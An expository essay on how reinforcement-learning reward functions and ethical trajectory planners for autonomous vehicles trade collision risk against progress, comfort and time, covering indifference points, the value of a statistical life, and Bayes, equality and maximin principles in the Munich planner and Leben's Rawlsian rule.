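Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, developed eight checks for mistakes in reward design and applied them to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten of these in detail. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function and training set-up, so they relied mostly on writing to the researchers.

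Knox and colleagues' simplest check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. They could calculate both totals for nine of the ten functions, and seven of those gave the crash the higher score.

Some reward functions gave far more weight to progress than to avoiding collisions. The function published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gave one point per metre of progress and took away 0.00002 points for total collision damage, so 0.02 millimetres of progress was enough to offset wrecking the car. The penalty for moving fully into the wrong lane was 2 points, 100,000 times the penalty for the wreck. Another function took away 100 points for hitting a pedestrian but gave 60 points for every tenth of a second spent driving at 60 km/h, so the car could offset the penalty in less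 than a fifth of a second.

The remaining two functions scored the parked car above the crash, but this doesn't reveal how many crashes they would accept in exchange for successful trips. To find out, Knox and colleagues calculated each function's indifference point, the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score equally well. If *G* is the total reward for a trip and *p* is the share of trips that succeed, the indifference point satisfies

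$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Rearranging gives the number of successful trips per crash:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{G(\text{parked})-G(\text{crash})}{G(\text{success})-G(\text{parked})}$$

Adding a half, for the distance covered before the crash, and multiplying by the length of the route gives the distance driven per collision.

For the junction function, Knox and colleagues assumed a 20-metre route, a four-second crossing and a 20-second time limit. A successful crossing takes 20 steps and scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway scores −0.1 − 10 = −10.1, and staying parked for 100 steps scores −1. Driving and staying parked therefore score equally when *p*, the probability of a successful crossing, is 9.1/10.9, or 0.835. At that rate, a car makes about five successful crossings per crash, or has one collision about every 110 metres. Any car that crashed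 less often would score higher by driving than by staying parked.

Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of a drunk American aged 16 or 17 by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37. None of the nine functions required safer driving than this. The strictest broke even at about one collision per kilometre, which is 2,000 times the estimated rate for the drunk teenager (roughly one every 2,000 km). For the junction function to break even at the teenager's rate, its collision penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000.

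A comparison per kilometre makes the junction function look slightly worse than it should, because junctions are more dangerous than open road, but that could hardly explain a gap of about 18,000 times. The indifference point also depends on choices other than the weights. For junctions with blocked views, the same researchers tripled the time limit to 60 seconds. If a successful crossing still takes four seconds, staying parked then scores −3, and the number of successful crossings needed to offset a crash falls below two, even though the crash penalty is unchanged.

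### Why researchers keep the penalty small

Researchers have a practical reason to keep collision penalties small. A system that learns by trial and error crashes constantly at first. If the penalty for crashing is too large, the system soon learns to stay still and never gets enough practice to drive well. *DriveMind* (2025) describes this failure in a system whose only reward was a penalty for collisions. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) kept the collision penalty small so that, early in training, the system would not lose points by starting to drive.

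Knox and colleagues anticipated this argument and suggested starting with a policy that can already drive, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. The second idea works only if someone has already chosen the proper value, which is the hard part.

The leniency matters less if a trained car drives much better than its reward function requires. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) used a very simple function: 1 point for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. Under this function, a car that crashes on half its trips and reaches its goal on the rest scores the same on average as one that stays parked. The trained system caused a collision in only 2.1 percent of test scenes, or about 0.6 percent when the researchers also used three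 hours of human driving data to keep it close to human habits.

The gap arises because training pushes a system towards the highest score it can reach, and every crash it avoids is worth 2 points. The function also has no direct penalty for delay, so a cautious system loses few points. The exchange rate matters when safety and progress conflict, as they do when somebody is waiting beside a crossing. Even 0.6 percent is not a good record, because each scene lasted nine seconds, so the rate is equivalent to one at-fault collision every 25 minutes. Some of those collisions may be artefacts of the test, because the other road users replayed recorded movements and could not react.

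Much better results are possible in simulation. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a system called Gigaflow over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, with copies of the same policy driving the cars around it. It went more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. According to Cornelisse and colleagues, achieving this result took nine individually tuned reward terms.

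### Tuning by trial and error

Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a system, watched it drive and adjusted the weights until they were satisfied. A designer who raises the collision penalty until the crashes stop has learned how large a penalty that algorithm needed, but not how bad a crash is.

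*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) found the same habit elsewhere. Of 24 experts in reinforcement learning, 92 percent had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. The researchers then gave 30 experts a toy problem, in which a simulated creature on a small grid has to stay fed but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Each expert chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function. In 68 percent of cases, the reward function was overfitted, meaning it suited the expert's chosen algorithm or settings but worked less well with others. In 53 percent, the highest-scoring behaviour was not what the expert wanted.

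Many of the experts had rated each situation by how good it seemed, but the algorithm adds up rewards over time. If being hungry but not thirsty earns as much as being fed, the creature earns the most by standing at the water and drinking forever. A road has many more situations than this grid, so there is little reason to expect fewer mistakes there.

Knox and colleagues also check for reward shaping, loopholes, missing terms and double counting. At least 13 of the 19 publications used reward shaping, which gives extra rewards for behaviour that usually accompanies good driving, such as staying in the centre of the lane. Shaping speeds up learning, but it can change which policy scores highest unless designers use methods that guarantee it does not. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is acting unpredictably. Double counting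 occurs if, for example, one term penalises collisions and another penalises repair bills, because damage to the car is then counted twice but injury to a pedestrian only once.

### Reward functions since 2025

Newer reward functions usually score a parked car above a crash, but their indifference points are still extremely lenient. Jaeger and colleagues' function for CARLA gives 100 points for completing the route. A collision ends the trip and deducts 1 point, so a crash halfway scores 49, while staying parked scores 0. Most of the penalty for a crash comes from the points the car can no longer earn. A crash at the start of the route loses 101 points, while one with 1 percent of the route left loses 2. Hitting someone near the destination therefore carries about a fiftieth of the penalty for hitting someone near the start.

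For another simulator, nuPlan, Jaeger and colleagues added a bonus for every moment without a crash, because the car had been driving aggressively on short routes. The bonus was intended to improve training, but it also corrected the ethical ordering, since staying parked now scores higher (60) than crashing halfway (49.6).

Other researchers use a benchmark score directly as the reward, including those behind *FocusDrive* (2026) and *NoRD* (2026). *NoRD* gives the formula for this score, the PDM score, as

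$$\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}+5\,\text{EP}}{12}$$

where NC is avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC is staying on the drivable area, TTC is keeping enough time before a possible collision, C is comfort and EP is progress. Each runs from 0 to 1. An at-fault collision with an NC of 0 makes the whole score 0, while a parked car with perfect marks for everything except progress gets 7/12.

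In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) gave simulated drivers 0.25 points for each waypoint and randomly varied their collision penalties, so that some avoided collisions above all else and others largely ignored them. They tested their system with the highest penalty, 2 points at 36 km/h. The table uses that penalty, assumes a trip with eight waypoints and leaves out the smaller terms.

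| Reward function | Crash halfway | Parked | Success | Successful trips per crash at the indifference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isele and colleagues (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| Jaeger and colleagues, CARLA | 49 | 0 | 100 | None, since a crash scores above parking |
| Jaeger and colleagues, nuPlan | 49.6 | 60 | 100 | 0.26 |
| PDM score, as in *NoRD* | 0 | 0.58 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Cornelisse and colleagues | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
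| Sisask and colleagues | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |

The drunk teenager would complete about 2,000 one-kilometre trips per crash, and many more of the short trips in these simulations. None of the functions comes close to that figure. The comparison is least fair for the PDM score, because *FocusDrive* and *NoRD* use it to refine systems that can already drive and for which staying parked is rarely a serious option.

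The exchange rates for comfort are no more carefully chosen. At the settings Sisask and colleagues used for testing, 20 seconds of hard braking or cornering carries the same penalty as a collision at 36 km/h. The reward function in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for a successful trip and deducts 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist.

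Reward functions also still have loopholes. Sisask and colleagues penalised cars for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so some cars drove around it in the oncoming lane. Jaeger and colleagues found that an older reward function gave a car reward for standing still at red lights, and the car sometimes learned to wait through the green light for the next red one.

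Researchers also still tune weights by results. *CARE-Drive* (2026) uses benchmark scores to compare several weights for an added progress reward, and the best one improves the score by only 0.101 points out of about 89. Jaeger and colleagues gained 2.6 points on nuPlan by copying the benchmark designers' weights, which count progress two and a half times as much as comfort. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) instead draws the weights at random during training, but the designer still chooses the range. There, the penalty for a collision at 36 km/h is one to four times the reward for reaching a goal.

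*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a measure of how closely a reward function's ranking of behaviours matches a person's. The measure could reveal a bad exchange rate between safety and time, comfort or money before training begins, but the result depends on whose preferences the designer uses.

### Putting a price on risk

Knox and colleagues suggested expressing every term of the reward function in money, so that the terms could be added without weights. The reward for a trip would then be its expected net benefit in dollars to everyone it affects. They arrived at this idea by trying to write individual terms themselves. Breaking the law, for example, can lead to a fine, hours in court or time in jail, which have no obvious common unit.

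Even progress is difficult to define. If reward is proportional to distance, a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Most passengers would much prefer the second taxi. A price based on what passengers would pay could reflect this preference, since few people would pay half the fare to be left halfway.

Economists already have a price for the risk of death, called the value of a statistical life. It is the total amount a population would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death, not the price of any particular person's life. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their own chance of dying by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $14.2 million.

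Economists often estimate this value from wages. They compare jobs that differ in risk of death, adjust for skill, location and other influences on pay, and calculate the extra pay for riskier jobs. If workers earn $1,420 more a year for an additional one-in-10,000 chance of dying, the implied value is again $14.2 million. Other studies ask people in surveys what they would pay for a safer product or road. Both methods have weaknesses, since workers may not know their risks and survey respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state.

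The current version of the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a value of $14.2 million per statistical life for analyses with a base year of 2025. The department has raised the figure from $9.1 million for 2012 to account for inflation and growth in real incomes. It also values travel time when it assesses new regulations, so it already makes the comparison between safety and time that an AV would need.

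Suppose an AV could save its passenger two minutes by driving faster, but doing so would add a one-in-100-million chance of killing a pedestrian. At $14.2 million per death, the added risk is valued at about 14 cents. If the passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, an invented but plausible figure, two minutes are worth 67 cents, so the AV should drive faster. It should slow down if the added risk is greater than about one in 21 million.

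At these prices, one death is equivalent to 710,000 hours of delay, or 81 years. Even if only one collision in a thousand caused a death, and injuries and damage were ignored, the average collision would be equivalent to 710 hours of delay, compared with 200 seconds in the junction function.

Uncomfortably, this calculation makes the acceptable risk to the pedestrian depend on the number of passengers. With four passengers, the two minutes are worth $2.67, so the AV should accept four times as much risk as with one. An empty AV on its way to collect someone should drive more slowly past the same pedestrian, unless the waiting customer's time counts too.

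### Objections to the price

One objection to using willingness to pay is that richer people can pay more to avoid the same risk. A company that used local estimates would therefore have its cars drive faster through poor neighbourhoods. A single national figure avoids this within a country, but pedestrians in poorer countries would still get less protection if the company used each country's own figure.

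Age raises a similar problem. In 2024, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission decided to value a child's life at twice an adult's. PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* reports that the commission withdrew the policy in February 2026. The Federal Register notice (2026) cites the economist Kip Viscusi, who saw "no sound rationale" for the commission's approach. Many people would still want a car to be more careful around children, and some would presumably pay more for one that was.

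A more serious objection is that the pedestrian in the example didn't consent to the added risk. The workers in wage studies took dangerous jobs and received extra pay for them, but the pedestrian receives nothing, while the passenger saves two minutes. If a fleet makes 100 million such trips, its passengers save 3.3 million hours, worth about $67 million, and one more pedestrian is expected to die. The total looks good because it offsets the pedestrians' losses with the passengers' gains. Somebody who would pay $142 to avoid a risk might demand much more than that to let a stranger impose it.

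The $14.2 million price applies only to small risks of death. People accept such a risk when they cross a road to buy coffee, but hardly anyone would accept certain death for $14.2 million. The price is therefore much better suited to choosing a speed on an ordinary street than to deciding what to do in the last second before a crash, when one person's chance of dying may be very high.

The deepest objection is that life and time are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures both. The philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test. Suppose a town can have safer streets or quicker journeys, and a resident thinks neither plan is better. If the plans were exactly equal in value, making the journeys one second quicker would make that plan better. If the resident still thinks neither is better, the plans were not equal, and a formula that assigns each a number misrepresents their values.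 An economist could answer that the resident is merely unsure and that more careful thought would reveal a price, which the test can't rule out.

The usual reply to all these objections is that every choice of speed already trades safety against time. Driving at 50 km/h where 40 is possible saves time but adds some risk, whether or not anyone has calculated the rate of exchange. Refusing to calculate it can also lead to more deaths. Suppose that driving more slowly would prevent one death for every 50,000 hours of delay on some streets, and one for every 2 million hours on others. Two million hours of delay would then prevent 40 deaths if a fleet slowed down only on the first kind of street, but only one if it slowed down only on the second.

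This is a strong argument for comparing choices with each other, but a weaker one for any particular price. People can choose between goods that have no common measure, as they do when they choose a career. A fleet operator could apply the same price everywhere and still set it too low. Some designers prefer to cap the risk instead of pricing it, though someone still has to choose the cap.

Carmakers may have commercial reasons to put different prices on lives. Shalev-Shwartz told Berk that Mobileye's software could make a sports car drive more aggressively and a minivan put the most emphasis on safety. If the sports car's driving style adds to the risk for pedestrians, its buyer has in effect put a lower price on their lives. Shalev-Shwartz also thinks all cars should meet the same standards, and regulators should decide whether they like how people drive in their cities. If carmakers had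 to state their prices in dollars, a regulator could at least check whether the sports car and the minivan used the same price.

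## Combining the risks of different people

An AV can use a price on risk to decide how much delay to accept for a given reduction in danger, but not how to weigh one person's danger against another's. The method in Google's patent simply adds up the penalties. Geisslinger and colleagues worried that a plain total would let an AV put one person in great danger for a small overall gain, so their Munich planner combines the total with two other principles.

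### How the Munich planner scores a trajectory

For each candidate trajectory, the planner uses its harm curves and collision probabilities to calculate a risk for every road user it has detected.

Risk changes from moment to moment along a trajectory. If the AV has a 1 percent chance of touching a cyclist after 1.0 seconds and a 1 percent chance after 1.1 seconds, these are mostly the same accident, and adding them would count it twice. The planner therefore takes the highest value along the way:

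$$R_i(u)=\max_t\; p_i(u,t)\,H_i(u,t)$$

Here *u* is the trajectory, *i* the road user, *p* the probability of a collision at time *t* and *H* its harm. Counting only the worst moment avoids double counting but understates the risk of long exposure. If a cyclist might wobble at any point while the AV is alongside, the chance of a collision at some point is higher than the chance at the worst moment.

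Next, the planner sets aside trajectories that are physically impossible or exceed a limit on risk, unless it has no alternative. It scores the rest on risk, comfort and progress. Leaving out a discount for people who created the danger, the risk part of the cost is

$$J_{\text{Risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M$$

Each *J* expresses one ethical principle and each *w* is its weight. Under the Bayes principle, the best trajectory is the one with the lowest average risk. For *n* road users,

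$$J_B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} R_i$$

Under the equality principle, the best trajectory is the one with the smallest differences in risk between people. The planner takes the gap between every pair of road users and averages the gaps:

$$J_E=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|R_i-R_j\right|$$

Under the maximin principle, the best trajectory is the one whose worst possible harm to anyone is smallest, however unlikely that harm may be:

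$$J_M=\left(\max_i H_i\right)^{\gamma}$$

This last term contains no probability, so it would normally be far larger than the other two. The exponent γ shrinks it, because a number below 1 gets smaller when raised to a higher power. Geisslinger set γ by experiment so that the average maximin cost would fall in a similar range to the other two costs.

### One overtaking manoeuvre, three answers

Suppose an AV carrying a passenger comes up behind a cyclist while another car approaches in the opposite lane. The AV can pass close to the cyclist, pull out wide, or steer between the two. Hitting the cyclist would cause a harm of 0.8 to the cyclist and none to the passenger. A head-on crash would cause a harm of 0.3 to the passenger and 0.3 to the oncoming driver. These figures are invented.

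| | A: close pass | B: wide pass | C: middle line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of hitting the cyclist | 0.001 | 0 | 0.0005 |
| Chance of a head-on crash | 0 | 0.002 | 0.0013 |
| Risk to the cyclist | 0.0008 | 0 | 0.0004 |
| Risk to the passenger | 0 | 0.0006 | 0.00039 |
| Risk to the oncoming driver | 0 | 0.0006 | 0.00039 |
| Bayes cost | **0.00027** | 0.00040 | 0.00039 |
| Equality cost | 0.00053 | 0.00040 | **0.000007** |
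| Worst possible harm | 0.8 | **0.3** | 0.8 |

Each principle favours a different line. The close pass has the lowest average risk, but the cyclist bears all of it. The middle line gives all three people almost the same risk. The wide pass rules out the worst injury but has one and a half times the total risk of the close pass.

The AV's choice therefore depends on the weights. If the Bayes and equality weights are both 1, those two terms add up to 0.0008 for A, 0.0008 for B and 0.0004 for C, so C leads by 0.0004. With an exponent of 10, the maximin term is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107, for A and C, and almost zero for B. The AV switches from C to B when

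$$w_M \times 0.107 > 0.0004,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w_M > 0.0037$$

If all three weights are 1, the maximin term is more than 250 times as large as C's lead, so the other two principles have almost no effect on the result. C wins at equal weights only if the exponent exceeds 35, so the exponent is also an ethical weight, although it looks like a technical setting.

Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their published test as an example. They thought the weights should come from a social consensus among all road users, and might differ between countries, cultures or even individuals. Anyone asked to agree on those weights would also need to know the exponent. An exponent that balances the three terms on average across many scenes can still let one of them determine a particular manoeuvre.

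The equality cost also depends on people who are in no danger. Suppose five pedestrians are on the far pavement, safe whichever line the AV takes. The middle line slightly endangers three people and the close pass endangers only one, so the middle line now creates more gaps in risk between endangered people and safe ones. With the pedestrians included, the equality cost is 0.00020 for the close pass and 0.00021 for the middle line. The equality principle was supposed to stop one person from carrying all the risk, but it now favours the close pass, which puts all the risk on the cyclist.

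Geisslinger applies the equality term to the individual risks from each possible collision rather than to each person's total. The AV calculates its passenger's risk from every neighbour, but each neighbour's risk only from the AV, so comparing totals would make the passenger look unfairly burdened. This correction makes the bystander problem worse, because each bystander adds two zeros to the list, one for their own risk and one for the passenger's risk from them. Two bystanders are enough to make the close pass look the most equal.

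Bystanders affect the Bayes cost too. Geisslinger and colleagues divide the summed risk by the number of road users so that the cost stays in the same range on busy and empty roads, but they don't divide the cost of delay. Going from three road users to eight cuts the Bayes cost of the close pass from 0.00027 to 0.0001, so the AV would accept nearly three times as much risk to the cyclist to save the same amount of time. Using the sum without dividing it would avoid this.

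### Where each principle fails

Geisslinger gives a two-person example against relying on each principle alone. In the example for the Bayes principle, one option gives one person a 50 percent chance of a harm of 1 and leaves the other safe. The second option gives both people a 50 percent chance of a harm of 0.6. Under the Bayes principle, the first option is better because its total risk is lower (0.5 against 0.6), but many people would prefer the second because it shares the danger and the injuries would be milder.

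The example against equality is more extreme. In the first option, both people are certain to suffer the greatest possible harm. In the second, one of them has a 10 percent chance of a harm of 0.1. The first option has the lower equality cost because both people face the same risk, even though it is far worse for both of them.

Adding the Bayes term doesn't fully solve this problem. Suppose an AV's passenger faces no risk and a cyclist faces a risk of 0.001. The Bayes cost is 0.0005 and the equality cost is 0.001, so the total is 0.0015 if both weights are 1. Now suppose another path raises the passenger's risk to 0.001 and leaves the cyclist's risk unchanged. The Bayes cost rises to 0.001, but the equality cost falls to zero, so the total falls to 0.001. The planner would choose this path, although it makes nobody safer.

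Philosophers call this levelling down. With these formulas, it can happen whenever the equality weight is more than half the Bayes weight and one person is safer than everyone else. Geisslinger and colleagues designed their discount for responsibility so that it could never make the AV raise someone's risk for no benefit. At the equal weights they tested, the equality term could make the AV do this, unless comfort, progress or the maximin term prevented it. Geisslinger's later thesis avoids the problem because it gives equality less than a quarter of the weight of Bayes.

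Geisslinger argues against maximin with a choice between two options for two people. One causes certain harms of 0.6 and 0.5, and the other gives each person a 50 percent chance of a harm of 1. Maximin selects the certain injuries. This is a mild example, since many people would do the same to avoid a 50 percent chance of death. The principle looks much worse when the severe harm is very unlikely. It would select a certain harm of 0.79 to everyone on the road over a one-in-a-billion chance of a harm of 0.8 to one person.

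Ignoring probability also creates a practical problem. The planner's predictions are bell-shaped curves that never reach zero, so every trajectory has some chance of hitting everyone nearby. In the overtaking case, if the cyclist's chance of being hit on the wide pass were one in a trillion instead of zero, the worst possible harm would rise from 0.3 to 0.8 and the wide pass would lose its advantage. A maximin planner therefore needs a probability cutoff below which it ignores a collision, so it still has to take probability into account.

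When every trajectory puts the same people at risk, the AV can reduce the worst harm mainly by driving more slowly. Geisslinger's measurements fit this, since the maximin cost was more closely related to the planner's cost for speed than the other principles' costs were.

### What happened in 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the combined planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of driving problems set in cities and on country roads and highways. They compared the combined planner with a selfish planner, which minimised only the AV's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. They left out the responsibility discount because the simulated traffic could not react to the AV.

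Most risks were close to zero, so the researchers compared the 100 highest for each group of people. The combined planner exposed the AV to about as much risk as the selfish one, but exposed other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less. The effect was weaker in the crashes themselves, where total harm to people outside the AV was similar under both planners. The researchers attributed this to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents.

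In the thesis, Geisslinger repeated the test with weights from an online survey (roughly 53 percent for Bayes, 12 percent for equality and 35 percent for maximin) and also tested each principle alone. The table gives the total harm from the simulated crashes. Harm is the probability of a serious injury, so a total of 15 means about 15 expected serious injuries. The figures for other vehicles are the harm to everyone outside the AV minus the harm to vulnerable road users.

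| Planner | AV | Other vehicles | Vulnerable road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 8.63 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.16 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Bayes only | 9.32 | 4.00 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 4.61 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 6.55 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| All three | 9.48 | 4.23 | 1.50 | 15.21 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the combined planner cut harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 56 percent. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm from vulnerable road users to the AV. But harm to the AV rose by only 0.51, while harm to people in other vehicles rose by 1.07, or about a third. People in other vehicles still suffered much less harm than under the standard planner.

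The Bayes principle alone achieved almost all of the benefit. Adding equality and maximin lowered harm to vulnerable road users by another 0.08, which is well within what chance could produce, and raised total harm by 0.31. These results are a good argument for counting other people's risk, but they give little reason to add the other two principles.

Equality alone protected pedestrians and cyclists best, but compared with Bayes alone, it reduced harm to them by only 0.69 and increased harm to the AV's passengers by 5.42. Maximin did badly for everyone. Its total harm was almost as high as that of the planner that ignored risk, and pedestrians and cyclists suffered more harm than under the selfish planner, even though a principle favouring the worst-off should help them.

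The absolute numbers mean little for real streets. Other road users followed fixed paths, so a car behind the AV might slowly run into it when a real driver would have braked. Only the AV could hit a wall or leave the road, which is the main reason it suffered the most harm in crashes even though its predicted risks were the lowest. Many scenarios were also deliberately difficult. In a 2023 competition on CommonRoad problems, the winning planners solved only 36 percent of the problems in one phase and 50 percent in the other.

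The planners' trajectories usually differed only slightly, so an observer could rarely tell from a single scenario which planner was driving. In a few scenarios, however, different principles favoured positions two seconds ahead that were more than 15 metres apart. Geisslinger suggests that these scenarios are the ones worth studying for ethical trade-offs. Other researchers can do so using the public code, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*. Rerunning all 2,000 scenarios takes about two days on ten parallel threads with a graphics processor.

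### Leben's rule for crashes

*A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Leben, 2017) proposes a different version of maximin from the Munich one. Leben's rule compares people's chances of survival, so it doesn't discard probability.

This difference matters in the overtaking case. If harm means the chance of dying in a collision, the person in most danger has a 99.92 percent chance of surviving the close pass, 99.94 percent for the wide pass and 99.96 percent for the middle line. Leben's rule selects the middle line, while the Munich maximin term favours the wide pass. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, criticised the Munich planner for taking some ethical principles out of context and combining principles that can directly oppose each other. The first complaint seems fair here, since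 giving priority to the worst-off person doesn't require ignoring how likely the harm is. The second is less damaging, because people use weights to handle conflicts between principles.

Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) applies Leben's rule to a case with one passenger and four pedestrians. If the AV brakes, it hits the pedestrians, each of whom has a 5 percent chance of surviving. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger has a 1 percent chance. Either way, everyone else has a 99 percent chance.

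1. Find the lowest chance of survival for each action. This is 5 percent for braking and 1 percent for swerving.
2. Take the action with the higher of these, which is braking.
3. If the lowest chances are tied, ignore them and compare the next lowest. If no difference ever appears, choose at random.

Braking leads to 3.81 expected deaths and swerving to 1.03. If the two low figures were swapped, with 1 percent for each pedestrian and 5 percent for the passenger, the AV would swerve. A difference of four percentage points thus determines whether about one death is expected or nearly four. Crash records are too unreliable to estimate risk that precisely. Under the Bayes principle, the AV would swerve in both cases, because a small error in one person's figure changes the total only slightly.

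The number of people may not matter even when everyone's chances are identical. Suppose the AV must hit either one pedestrian or five, and anyone it hits has a 5 percent chance of survival. If step 3 removes every 5 percent from the comparison, only the people with a 99 percent chance remain on each side, and the AV tosses a coin. Keeling points out that philosophers and economists already called the repeated form of maximin "leximin", and that with complete information leximin would save the greater number. The usual version of leximin removes one person from each side at a time. After it matches the single pedestrian with one of the five, four people with a 5 percent chance remain on one side and none on the other.

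One of the three objections Leben considered is that survival isn't all that matters, since a young person who dies loses more years of life than an old one. The rule could include life years, but the AV would then need health data about everyone on the street. Another objection is that the rule protects whoever is least likely to survive, so people have less reason to protect themselves. This is the helmet problem again, and the answer is that such dilemmas are rare, while a helmet is useful in every other crash.

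The remaining objection is that the AV kills more people than it has to. Leben replied that the result would seem less strange to someone who really didn't know whether they would be the passenger or a pedestrian, and that every moral rule has counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently. The first reply is the important one. The second is true but weak, because some rules have terrible results more often than others.

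### Whether anyone would choose maximin

Leben assumes that self-interested people would use maximin behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where nobody knows who they will turn out to be. But someone equally likely to be any of the five people in the example has a 24 percent chance of survival if the AV brakes and a 79 percent chance if it swerves, so a self-interested person would surely want it to swerve.

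*Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (Harsanyi, 1975) argued against Rawls's use of maximin. Harsanyi recalled that maximin was a popular rule for decisions under uncertainty from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s, until its supporters saw that it often led to "wholly unacceptable practical decisions". Most theorists then moved to maximising expected utility. For a person with an equal chance of being anyone on the road, the Bayes cost is exactly their expected harm, so the veil of ignorance supports Bayes at least as well as maximin.

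Rawls's defenders can answer that people behind the veil don't know the probabilities. This is more plausible for a whole society than for a street, where the AV has counted the people and estimated each person's risk. Gustafsson (2018), in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, agrees that people who gave themselves an equal chance of being anyone would choose the highest average well-being. He argues that people behind the veil would reject Rawls's principle even if they didn't know the probabilities.

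Keeling's case against Leben uses an assumption from decision theory called the Archimedean property. If you prefer a good outcome to a middling one, and the middling one to a bad one, you would give up a certain middling outcome for a gamble between the good and the bad, provided the chance of the bad one was small enough. Leben's rule conflicts with this. If one action gives 999 people a 99 percent chance of survival and one person a 1 percent chance, and another gives all 1,000 a 2 percent chance, the rule selects the second. It would do so even with a billion people. From behind the veil, you would be giving up an almost certain escape to avoid a tiny chance of being the person with the 1 percent chance.

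Keeling also doubts that the choice Leben describes resembles the one Rawls described. Rawls's people distribute primary goods, which are things anyone would want whatever their plans. A probability of survival may not be a primary good, even though survival is. In that case, Leben's people are choosing between gambles and have more reason to consider the odds.

In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben defended maximin differently, arguing that moral theories are attempts to solve the problem of cooperation and that maximin solves it best. A standard example of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners each do better by informing on the other, whatever the other does. If both inform, each serves five years, and if both stay silent, each serves two. If only one informs, the informer goes free and the other serves ten. Maximin favors mutual silence, because the worst-off prisoner then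 serves only two years. But mutual silence also has the lowest total, four years compared with ten for every other outcome, so this example supports adding up the harms just as well.

Maximin can fail the worst-off if an AV applies it one manoeuvre at a time. The forum essay *Towards Just AI Systems* argues that fair treatment in each separate decision doesn't guarantee the best overall position for whoever does worst. Suppose that, in the overtaking case, three people each take one turn as cyclist, passenger and oncoming driver. Each person accumulates a risk of 0.0008 if every AV passes close, 0.00118 if every AV takes the middle line, as Leben's rule requires, and 0.0012 if every AV passes wide. The middle and wide lines, which looked fairer on each trip, therefore leave all three people worse off than passing close.

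This is probably the best argument for the Bayes principle in a large fleet, because small gains and losses can even out over a lifetime of travel. The argument fails for people who don't change roles. Somebody who always cycles would face a total risk of 0.0024 over three close passes and none over three wide ones. How much equality matters therefore depends partly on how many people only ever cycle or walk, which a planner can't determine from a single manoeuvre.

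### Egoistic, altruistic and collective risk

The Munich planner calculates every risk from the AV's own information. In their February 2026 study, Tolksdorf and colleagues consider this a mistake. An AV overtaking through a driver's blind spot may calculate with high confidence that it has enough room, while the driver does not know it is there.

Their planner therefore estimates two risks for each neighbour. The AV's risk from neighbour *o* at time *t* is $R^{\text{AV}}_{o,t}$, and the neighbour's risk from the AV is $R^{\text{other}}_{o,t}$. With *N* neighbours, the possible costs are

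$$J_{\text{ego}}=\frac{w_R}{N}\sum_{t}\sum_{o} d_t\,R^{\text{AV}}_{o,t}\qquad J_{\text{alt}}=\frac{w_R}{N}\sum_{t}\sum_{o} d_t\,R^{\text{other}}_{o,t}\qquad J_{\text{coll}}=\frac{J_{\text{ego}}+J_{\text{alt}}}{2}$$

where *w*<sub>R</sub> is the weight on risk and *d*<sub>t</sub> can make later risks count for less. An egoistic AV minimises its own risk, an altruistic one minimises everyone else's, and a collective one minimises the average of the two. Unlike the Munich planner, this one adds up risk over time, so long exposure costs more, though a single possible accident may count several times.

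The collective cost is the Bayes principle with a separate estimate for each party. If the parties in the overtaking case agree on the probabilities, the egoistic cost is lowest for the close pass, where the passenger faces no risk. The collective cost is also lowest there, so a planner that counts everyone can still put all the risk on the cyclist. Only an altruistic AV would pull out wide, because it would ignore the danger to its own passenger.

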